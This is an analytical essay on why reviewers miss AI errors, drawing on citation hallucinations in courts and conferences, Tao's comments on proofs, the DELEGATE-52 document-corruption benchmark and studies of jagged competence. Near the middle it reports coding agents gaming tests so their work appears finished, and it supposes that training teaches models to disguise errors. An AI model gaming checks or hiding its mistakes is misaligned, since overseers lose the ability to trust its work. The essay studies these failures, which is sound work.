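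In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, a defence lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes how he put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge entered default judgment against his client.

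Judges have missed fabrications too. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with AI. The order cited a non-existent appellate decision and included invented legislative text, the wrong parties and statements from people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge's court called the errors "clerical", and that an appeals court took the case away from him in October 2026.

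In published accounts that identify who caught the error, it was usually a judge, a clerk or someone on the other side, who found that the cited decision did not exist or did not contain the quoted words. WPSU's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania judge, Matthew Wolf, who interrupted two veteran lawyers' oral argument to go through their brief's misquotations one by one and asked whether AI had written it. He suspected AI because of the bad citations, and nothing suggests that he had sensed a problem from the style. Judges and clerks have to look up the authorities to decide a case, so they catch fabrications without an instinct for them.

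Peer reviewers rarely need to open every reference. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted to the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, for references that its software could not find online or in academic databases. Its staff then checked each flagged reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 fabricated citations that remained, which appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers.

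GPTZero sells detection software and so has an interest in the result, but Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found the same problem independently. In *HalluCitation Matters*, they analysed all papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference. Both studies cover only accepted papers, so they cannot show how many fabrications reviewers spotted in rejected papers. They also cannot show whether reviewers looked at the references and were fooled, or never looked. Controlled studies of reviewers, in which researchers plant the errors, are better suited to that question.

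### When knowing the subject helps

An expert can sometimes spot an invented source because she knows her field. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong, with three wrong years. Kalai could reject them without looking anything up. Similarly, the lawyers in the Mississippi case presumably knew who the parties were and who had given statements. In both cases the reader knows every title or name that could be correct, so an unfamiliar one must be wrong.

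Most experts are not in that position with sources. Charlotin told AFP that no lawyer knows all past cases, so when a chatbot produces something that looks like a citation, "the only way to know it actually exists is to check it." If a lawyer wouldn't recognize most real cases, failing to recognize one is weak evidence that it was fabricated.

Not recognising a case is stronger evidence that it was invented when the reader knows more of the real cases. The *Flycatcher* brief cited 14 invented cases and 46 real ones. A lawyer who recognised 30% of the real cases and none of the invented ones would find about 32 real cases unfamiliar, along with all 14 fakes. An unfamiliar case would then have a 30% chance of being invented, compared with 23% for any case in the brief. The likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so unfamiliarity would be nearly useless to her as a warning. A specialist who instead recognised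 90% of the real cases would find only about 5 of them unfamiliar, and roughly three-quarters of the cases she didn't know would be fakes. Her likelihood ratio is 10, which makes unfamiliarity a very useful warning.

An expert without complete knowledge of her field can still catch a fabrication that would be famous if it were real. A tax lawyer may not have heard of most minor rulings, but she would have heard of a supreme court decision that overturned a rule she applies every week. Models can just as easily invent a routine ruling to support a routine point, though, and she wouldn't expect to have heard of one like that.

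Recognition can also mislead an expert. One reference that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed as fabricated had the title and venue of a real paper, but every listed author was wrong, and all of them were prominent scholars in computing education. A newcomer would have had no opinion about the names, but an expert would have found them reassuring unless she remembered who wrote the paper.

A trainee with a legal database can check whether a case exists more reliably than a senior partner can guess, and software can do much of the searching. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors from court cases and found that 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. But to catch the last two kinds, the trainee has to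 read the decision.

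## Errors inside otherwise flawless work

A reviewer can expose a fabricated citation by looking it up. Other AI errors, such as one invalid step in a proof or one altered amount in a ledger, appear in work that is real and mostly correct, and a language model writes the wrong line as neatly as the right ones.

### Proofs that look right

The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, compared human and AI proofs in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Terence Tao*). He said that readers can tell a bad human proof pretty quickly because it makes really basic mistakes, while AI-generated proofs "can look superficially flawless." Their errors are often subtle, he said, but stupid once someone spots them, and "no human would've actually made that mistake."

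If AI proofs look flawless, a reviewer loses the signs she uses to decide which proofs to suspect. If their errors are ones no person would make, she also loses much of her sense of where to look within a suspicious proof, because she developed that sense from seeing where people go wrong.

Fridman, who programs, recognised the problem. Programmers use the term "code smell" for signs that a programmer did poor work, such as the careless names that Butler and colleagues counted. Fridman said he can spot low-quality human code immediately, whereas in AI code he eventually finds something obviously dumb that looks like good code.

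Tao's comparison is partly between amateurs and professionals, because the bad human proofs he had in mind came from people without formal training. A professional's incorrect proof can look excellent. Earlier in the interview, he described past attempts to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, never produce infinite speeds. He said they all failed because there was always "some sign error or some subtle mistake."

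People need years of training to write like mathematicians, and that training also teaches them to avoid basic mistakes. A professional-looking proof is therefore decent evidence that a human author knows the subject. A language model can learn the style from published papers without becoming equally reliable at the mathematics, so its style is much weaker evidence.

Tao has also tried working with an AI system on a problem whose solution he already knew. He had to keep steering it back to the right method and checking output that looked right but had a problem on, say, line 17. He found this more exhausting than doing the mathematics alone. He could at least compare each step with a proof he knew, which a reviewer of new work cannot do.

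The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports a different remark from the same interview, that models lack a sense of which proof strategies are promising. A model with this sense would take fewer wrong turns, but its remaining errors would not necessarily be easier for a person to see.

These are one expert's impressions of mid-2025 models, and he gave no counts. Still, they suggest measuring how often wrong work looks as good as right work.

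### What a tidy page is worth

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 pieces of human work, and 100 of them are wrong. Suppose also that 60 of the wrong pieces look untidy, as do 180 of the 900 right ones. An untidy piece then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while a tidy one has about a 5% chance (40 of 760). If the reviewer reads the 240 untidy pieces closely and skims the rest, she can catch 60 of the 100 errors.

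Now suppose an AI system produces a batch that also has 100 errors, but 98 of the wrong items and 891 of the right ones look tidy. Of the 989 tidy items, 98 are wrong, so a tidy item has a 9.9% chance of being wrong, and she learns almost nothing from its appearance. If she keeps the rule she learned from human work, she will put the chance at about 5% and expect around 55 errors in the whole batch, when there are 100.

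Untidiness is still a warning sign in the AI batch, where 2 of the 11 untidy items are wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 2, compared with 3 in the human batch. But if she reads those 11 items closely, she will catch only 2 errors. A fairly valid cue can be nearly useless if it hardly ever appears. The bigger change is in what a tidy appearance means. Its likelihood ratio was 0.5 in the human batch, which justified some relief, but it is 0.99 in the AI batch, which justifies almost none.

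An AI system might also make fewer mistakes than people do. If only 50 of its 1,000 items were wrong, with the same proportions of tidy work, a tidy item would have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer's old rule would be right by luck. But she couldn't tell from the look of the pages whether the batch had 50 errors or 100.

### Documents that change during editing

One way to find hidden errors is to ask a model to change a document, ask it to undo the change, and compare the result with the original. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) did this with 19 language models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes, computer code, crystallography files and sheet music.

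One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Laban and colleagues chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, using a mix of editing tasks, and nobody corrected the document along the way. They also gave the model related but irrelevant files, as often happens in an office.

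To score the results, the researchers wrote software for each kind of document that extracts the content and compares it with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower a model's score, but changing a single digit to make it 800 grams lowers the score a lot.

By the end, the models had lost an average of 50% of the content, and the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25%. The table shows these three and three others.

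| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one critical failure | Share of the loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |

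A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for at least 80% of the loss in every model. Better models have fewer critical failures, and these happen later. Many of their other round trips are close to perfect.

Averages therefore describe individual documents poorly. Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points per run, but only 38.1% of its runs had one, so an affected run lost about 50 points, or around half its score. Most of its documents came through in fairly good shape. The same calculation gives a loss of about 54 points per affected run for Claude Opus 4.6 and 48 for GPT-5.4. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the top models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", but the 25% is the average share of content lost, not how often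 a model makes an error.

Checking only the first few results can easily give someone the wrong impression. In 84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the first three round trips had no critical failure, but about a quarter of those runs had one during the next seven round trips. Early results can also mislead someone choosing between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but finished 16 points apart.

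### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues separated missing content from content that was present but wrong in the 38 kinds of document with countable elements, such as the entries in a ledger. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers note that deletions may be easier to spot because the document shrinks, whereas finding corrupted content requires careful review.

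Applying these shares to the overall scores gives a rough idea of what improved. GPT-4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to corruption, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 6 or 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption. So nearly all of the improvement was in deletion, which is easier to notice. GPT-4o's corruption figure is lower than it would otherwise be, since a model can't corrupt an entry it has already deleted. The contrast was also smaller when the researchers labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

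Some common safeguards catch only missing content. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that people should check the word count of documents an AI system isn't supposed to change. That would catch a model that drops 40 entries from a ledger, but not one that moves a payment to the wrong category or alters its amount.

Laban and colleagues did not test how many of the errors human reviewers would miss, but they did test an automated reader. They gave GPT-5.4 nearly 10,000 pairs of original and returned documents and asked it to rate how well the content matched. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the benchmark's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among returned documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.47. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents that resembled the original.

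An expert might do better than GPT-5.4, especially on a document she knows. But GPT-5.4 had the original beside the damaged copy, and a reviewer often has only the finished document. Even with both versions, she would have trouble using software that marks the differences. If she had asked the model to split a ledger into ten files, almost every line would have moved, and the software would mark the legitimate changes along with the errors.

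### What the benchmark can and cannot show

The loss depends heavily on the conditions. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents about 1,000 tokens long, but 60% at 10,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) It scored 71.5 on the main test, 77.8 without the irrelevant files, and 68.3 with tools to run code and edit files, although Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up for the tools and did not try to optimise it. When four GPT models repeated one editing task instead of rotating through several, their final scores were roughly 20 points higher.

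Models also did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, highly structured files. Python code was the only one of the 52 kinds of document on which most models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold for 11 kinds. A programmer could have good reason to trust a model with Python but would be wrong to extend that trust to the project's written documentation.

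The round-trip method needs no answer key, which let three researchers cover 52 fields, but it shows only the combined result of two edits. If a ledger comes back damaged, the result doesn't show whether the error came from splitting it or merging it. A model can also score well by making a poor edit that is easy to reverse. In a check of more than 12,000 editing steps, GPT-5.4 judged that models had attempted only part of the task in about one in six, so the scores may overstate how well models did the work.

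Other features make the test harsher than most real use. Few people would request 20 large changes to a document without looking at it, and models had no chance to correct themselves after a complaint. The editing tasks also had to be reversible, which excluded summaries, rewrites for style and most open-ended writing.

The same researchers made some of these points in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after their paper had attracted attention. They called DELEGATE-52 a stress test and wrote that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools. This is plausible, but they gave no figures for how much these help, and Microsoft sells such systems. They also reported losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, with an average of less than 1% for Python.

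Scores rose quickly, from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, the newest model in the test with a stated date. Models released since then probably lose fewer points. The figures matter less to a reviewer than the pattern that, as models improved, severe errors became rarer but a larger share of them were hard to see.

### Training on what people approve

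Tao partly blamed reinforcement learning for flawless-looking errors. In this kind of training, a person or a program scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. He said it had trained models to produce text that looks correct, which is good enough for many purposes.

When people score a model's answers during training, the model learns to avoid the kinds of errors they notice, because answers with those errors score badly. An answer with an overlooked error scores as well as a correct one, so the training does nothing to discourage that error.

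Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers before training, and 200 of them are wrong. Half of the errors are crude, and raters catch 90% of those. The other half are subtle, and raters catch 20%. If training removes the share of each kind that raters catch, 10 crude errors and 80 subtle ones remain. The model's accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, but a reviewer who catches each kind of error as often as the raters did will now catch only 28% of its errors, down from 55%.

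The problem gets worse if the model sometimes learns to make an error less visible instead of correcting it, since raters reward both. The last row of the table shows the result if 40 of the 90 crude errors that disappeared became subtle ones.

| | Wrong answers | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that reviewers miss | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 110 | 90 | 55% |
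| After training, errors corrected | 90 | 25 | 65 | 28% |
| After training, 40 errors disguised | 130 | 33 | 97 | 25% |

In the last case, the model does make fewer mistakes, and the developer would see a clear improvement in the ratings, with raters approving 967 of the 1,000 answers, up from 890. But more errors get past the reviewer than before, and an answer she approves is still about 10% likely to be wrong.

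The people who rate AI answers for training, like reviewers, learned what mistakes look like from other people's work. If raters mark answers down for hesitant wording, untidy layout and basic slips, training will remove the cues reviewers use to spot errors, whether or not it removes the errors themselves. Language models would have some of this polish anyway because they learn from edited text, but training on ratings pushes them further toward it.

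The pressure should be weaker where raters check answers thoroughly. But Tao said in the interview that developers can't hire enough people to grade billions of training runs, and that paying them to check the mathematics, instead of just giving a thumbs up or down, would cost too much. He mentioned an alternative, software that verifies formal proofs and rejects subtle errors as readily as crude ones.

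The Python result in DELEGATE-52 fits this account. Developers can train a model to code by running what it writes, and Laban and colleagues relate their finding to earlier work in which models did best in fields where a program can check the answer. But models also train on an enormous amount of Python, which could explain the result equally well.

A person who doesn't understand an answer usually struggles to explain it, so a colleague's full and fluent explanation is a reason to trust her. A language model can also write a full and fluent explanation for a wrong answer. If its explanations are equally fluent for right and wrong answers, their fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives a reviewer no evidence. A longer explanation may still reassure her, because, as Kahneman observed, people feel confident when a story hangs together. An explanation is still useful to a reviewer who checks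 its steps, since each step is a claim that could turn out to be false.

Automatic checks can also reward the appearance of success if they measure the wrong thing. In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, researchers asked two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a software library, a package of code that other programs can use. They scored the work with 222 tests. Without access to the tests, the agents delivered an unfinished library, and their scores reflected this. When they could use the tests while working, their scores were nearly perfect, but the working code was in a demonstration page, and the library was unused or missing. A programmer who judged the work by its test results would have approved it. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the library separately, then confirmed each finding by disabling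 code to see what changed.

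## Failures on easy items beside successes on hard ones

When every page looks equally good, a reviewer can still focus on the parts that were hard. An auditor may skim a client's bank reconciliations and spend her afternoon on the tax provision, because a bookkeeper who can handle the tax provision almost never gets a reconciliation wrong. This saves time because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, people tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know.

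Users of language models often report that a model solves a hard problem and then fails at something a beginner could do. Researchers call this kind of ability jagged, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apparently coined the phrase "jagged intelligence". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users have trouble telling where the failures are, because a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

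The best-known examples of AI failing easy tasks are out of date. In 2024, many people posted chatbots' claims that "strawberry" contains two r's. Models process text as tokens rather than single letters, so they have no direct access to the spelling. But a model that works through a problem in steps before answering can write out the letters and count them, and current models generally get this right. A reviewer who distrusts AI only on letter counting is relying on the failures of models that few people still use.

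One failure on an easy item doesn't show how often models fail on such items. To find that out, researchers have to compare people and models on the same items.

### Ranking items by difficulty

An item's human difficulty is the share of people who get it wrong, so a question that 90 of 300 students get wrong has a human difficulty of 30%. Researchers usually rank items by human difficulty and by how difficult they are for AI models, then compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

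Ranking items by their difficulty for AI takes more than one model, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as if they were a class of students. They gave them questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, the American college admission test. Real students had already taken all of these questions. Li and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

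> probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is a point above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers estimates how hard each item was for the models.

The rank correlation between that estimate and the difficulty for students was 0.13 for the medical exam, about 0.3 for the two verbal tests and 0.39 for mathematics. Li and colleagues call this a systematic misalignment, which is accurate for their purpose of learning whether models could stand in for students when test developers try out new questions.

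A reviewer cares more about which way the two lists disagree. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. On the other tests, the figure was between 22% and 32%. Of the third that students found easiest, at most 1.3% on any test were failed by most models. So the lists disagree mainly because models succeed where people fail, which does no harm to a reviewer who skips the easy parts.

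That 1.3% counts only failures shared by most of the models. If each model failed a different 5% of the easy questions, no question would be missed by most of them, and the figure would be zero. A reviewer usually deals with one model at a time, so she needs to know how many easy questions that model gets wrong.

### Why a low correlation can mislead

Most of a model's errors can be on hard items even when the correlation is low. Suppose people find half of a batch of 1,000 items easy and half hard. A weaker model gets 200 wrong and a stronger one gets 20 wrong, with 90% of each model's errors in the hard half.

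| | Errors in hard half | Errors in easy half | Share of errors in hard half | Rank correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 180 | 20 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Stronger model | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0.11 |

A reviewer who reads only the hard half catches 90% of the errors from either model. The correlation falls because the stronger model gets nearly everything right, so there is little variation between items for human difficulty to predict. Something like this probably happened with the medical exam, where more than 90% of the models solved about three-quarters of the questions.

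Other research fits this explanation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5's results had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how difficult the questions were for people. In their own experiment, they asked the much stronger Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer 15 fraction problems as a typical student would, and the correlation was only 0.24. It rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when they told the model which skills each imaginary student had and lacked. These results are only suggestive, because the two studies used different tests, and a model that follows an instruction to lack a skill will fail the problems that need it.

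### Easy questions that models fail

Some studies have found that models fail on questions that people find fairly easy. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 Japanese quiz questions from a mobile game that records how many players get each one right. Players averaged 41.6%, and GPT-4o scored 95.0%. Overall, models made more errors on questions that more people got wrong. But in half of the set-ups tested, models did worst on questions that only 20% to 40% of players got wrong, which are fairly easy for this game.

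One of these questions asked for the portable light used for camping whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two-thirds of players answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". A reviewer who reread the question would catch this error, but she might not bother to reread such an easy one.

The players' results do not measure only difficulty, because players can press the buzzer before they have seen the whole question, and some of their errors come from haste. Several of the set-ups also gave GPT-4o only part of the question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about current models. The finding that people and models have trouble for different reasons is more lasting. GPT-4o got 3.4% of questions wrong when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% when the answer had no entry, while the players' results hardly changed.

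*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared three models with 267 first-year students on a multiple-choice physics test. On one question that 87% of the students got right, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts. The researchers traced the problem to the question's translation. A physicist who judged the question by its physics would have called it easy and moved on. Asking the model again would almost certainly have produced another wrong answer.

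*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* suggests one way such gaps can arise. It studies very small networks trained on a task that requires them to work out an intermediate quantity first. The networks learned a rough version of that quantity, accurate mainly where the task depended on it. Their average error was more than thirty times smaller than the researchers' threshold for success, but they still failed on inputs constructed to test them. Many of their misreadings were close to particular cutoff values.

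If large models learn in a similar way, their errors will depend partly on where an input falls relative to these gaps, which people have no reason to find difficult. The researchers say the rough intermediate step explains only some of the failures, even in their small networks.

### What researchers count as difficult

Two other studies that seem to contradict each other measured difficulty in quite different ways. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers. He called a question difficult to mark if human markers disagreed about the scores. He found no relationship between this difficulty and how well the models' scores matched the human ones, and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

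All 890 results come from the same ten exam questions, so Hardy had only ten levels of human agreement to compare. His estimate of the effect is close to zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. Markers may also disagree because the marking guide is vague, not because some of them got the answer wrong. Still, his results give a reviewer a reason not to trust a model's judgment just because all her colleagues would have agreed on the answer. Models had particular trouble with questions that required them to interpret meaning, and Hardy suspects that children's unusual spelling also confuses them.

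El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, found a clearer relationship. They compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language, such as judging the sentiment of Arabic text or ranking English documents by relevance. The rank correlation between people's and models' scores was 0.52 overall, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 for individual models. With only 19 combinations, the true overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

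This correlation compares whole tasks, so a reviewer can't use it to choose which items to check within a task. An auditor who learned that people and models both do worse on tax than on payroll would be right to spend more time on tax, but she still wouldn't know whether the model's payroll errors are in the entries a person would get wrong.

Part of the shared difficulty also comes from questions without a clear answer. On a task that asked which emotion a sentence expressed, people scored 45.8% and GPT-5 scored 37.5%, but the two people who did the task agreed on only 52% of the sentences. One sentence, about feeling like a "noob" when customers make dull jokes, could express sadness or anger. People and models may both score badly on such items without making a mistake that a reviewer would want to correct.

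### Dutch word puzzles

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tests current models on 200 puzzles and has human results for each one. Each puzzle gives three clues to one Dutch word. In one, the clues are a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the name of the drink and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle and solved 54% on average. The researchers grouped the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them.

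The table shows four of the models. The last column, calculated from the accuracy in each group, gives the share of each model's errors that were on the 57 puzzles all three people solved. If a model's errors were unrelated to how hard people found the puzzles, that share would be about 28.5%, because those puzzles make up 28.5% of the test.

| Model | Solved overall | Solved, of 43 puzzles that no person solved | Solved, of 57 puzzles that all three people solved | Share of errors on those 57 |
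|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 55.8% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 31.8% | 78.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 63.2% | 93.3% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 72.5% | 95.3% | 12% |

All four models did much better on the puzzles that people found easy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, but more than half of its errors were still on those puzzles. Some puzzles are probably hard for people and models for the same reason, since both did better when the answer was a common word.

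Easy puzzles also make up a smaller share of the three stronger models' errors than of Gemma's. This is weak evidence against the idea that errors shift towards easy items as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol made only about three errors per pass through the 57 easy puzzles, so one or two puzzles could account for the difference between it and Luna.

### Whether the wrong answers are the same

An expert who knows the common mistakes in her field could recognise an AI error if it were one of them. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested whether models and students favour the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability that a model assigned to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. The correlation was moderate, and smaller models matched the students about as well as larger ones, even though they made more mistakes overall. A teacher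 who knows which wrong answers are popular can therefore partly predict which wrong answer a model will give, but she is less able to predict which questions it will get wrong.

People and models can also be inconsistent in the same way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a fill-in-the-blank question about soup. Both groups did well when the correct answer was that the soup gets warmer, but badly when the question said the soup was on the table, so that it would get colder. People who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it later, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their errors.

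Van Noord and Voors sorted the wrong answers to their puzzles by type for one run of GPT-5.6 Sol and for the better of the two people who had attempted all 200 puzzles. Most wrong answers from both were words that fitted some of the three clues. Of these, 13 of Sol's 16 fitted two clues, compared with 16 of the person's 31. A word that fits two clues looks more convincing than one that fits only one, so a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept it.

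The person also left 47 of their 79 failed puzzles blank, so a reviewer can see where to look. Sol left 7 of its 28 failed puzzles blank, and only because it ran out of the computing budget for its answer. People often know which easy-looking puzzles they couldn't solve, but someone reading a page of Sol's answers would mostly see a plausible word in every space.

### What skipping the easy parts costs

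The Dutch results give a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer would miss by skipping the puzzles people find easy. GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 22 or 23 errors in 200 puzzles. If a reviewer skips the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, she saves 28.5% of the work and misses 12% of the errors. If she also skips the 53 that two of the three people solved, she saves 55% of the work and misses 27% of the errors. If she skipped the same numbers of puzzles at random, she would miss 28.5% and 55% of the errors on average.

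Human difficulty is therefore a useful cue here. When no person solved a puzzle, the likelihood ratio for an error by Sol is about 3, which raises the chance of a wrong answer from 11% for a random puzzle to 27.5%. This is a stronger cue than commit time, programmer seniority or careless variable names were in human code. When everyone solved a puzzle, the likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so there is less reason to suspect an error, but Sol still gets one in 21 of these puzzles wrong.

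A reviewer who skips the parts she considers easy would probably miss more errors in practice than in a test. Van Noord and Voors had three people's answers to each puzzle, whereas she has to guess how hard each part of a document would be for a person. Zhou and colleagues note that even experts' estimates of how hard test questions are agree only moderately with the actual results. If she wrongly considers a part easy, she will skip it and miss any errors in it.

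Word puzzles also leave out a lot of routine office work. Copying entries from one file to another takes more patience than skill, and an experienced auditor might well leave it unchecked. But the best models Laban and colleagues tested lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 such edits. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear how far this counts as failing at something easy. Still, a reviewer who saved her time for the difficult analysis could have missed most of the damage.

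The size of the loss also depends on whether the easy parts are similar. In the puzzles, each item is separate, so failing one produces one error. A monthly report may repeat the same simple step 50 times. If the wording of that step misleads the model as the physics question did, nearly all 50 results will be wrong, and a reviewer who skips simple steps will miss them all. She could have found the problem by checking any two or three.

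## Whether people expect AI to err as humans do

A reviewer who skims the easy parts of an AI draft assumes that AI systems find easy what people find easy. Instincts she learned from human work can mislead her only if she still follows them when reviewing AI work. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term human projection for the expectation that an AI system will succeed and fail where a person would.

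### Judging ability from one answer

Dreyfuss and Raux start with how people judge each other. A teacher learns more about a new pupil who gets a very easy sum wrong than about one who gets a hard sum wrong, since even weak pupils usually get the easy one right. The researchers call this reasoning the ability model. It assumes that each person has one level of ability in a subject, each problem has one level of difficulty, and more able people do at least as well on every problem. Failing an easy problem is then stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

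For example, suppose the teacher thinks the new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose also that strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 88% of easy problems and 12% of hard ones.

| What the teacher sees | Chance if the pupil is strong | Chance if the pupil is weak | Chance that the pupil is strong, up or down from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
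| Easy problem right | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Easy problem wrong | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Hard problem right | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| Hard problem wrong | 50% | 88% | 36% |

A teacher who sees a pupil get an easy problem wrong will expect that pupil to do worse on everything else in the subject. This inference works well for pupils, and test designers use formulas with the same properties, such as the Rasch model that Li and colleagues fitted.

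The same reasoning can go wrong for an AI system. People know roughly which problems other people find hard, but not which ones the system finds hard, so they fill the gap with human difficulty:

> perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Someone with a λ of 0 does not project human difficulty onto AI at all, and someone with a λ of 1 assumes that a task is as hard for AI as it is for humans. If a system fails easy and hard sums equally often, a person who projects fully will still take a wrong answer to an easy sum as a sign that the system is bad at mathematics.

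### Forecasts for people and for ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux compared people and ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They gave the problems to adults online to measure how hard people found them, and to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, versus 67% for the average person, and it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

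In a further experiment, participants each solved ten problems and estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had got each one right. They earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, the estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and about a 65% chance of solving the hardest, which was too low. A reviewer with those beliefs would expect errors to be 3.5 times as common in the hardest work as in the easiest, so she would spend her time on the hardest. If she had equal amounts of each and time to check half the total, she would find about half of ChatGPT's errors, the same as if she had chosen what to check at random.

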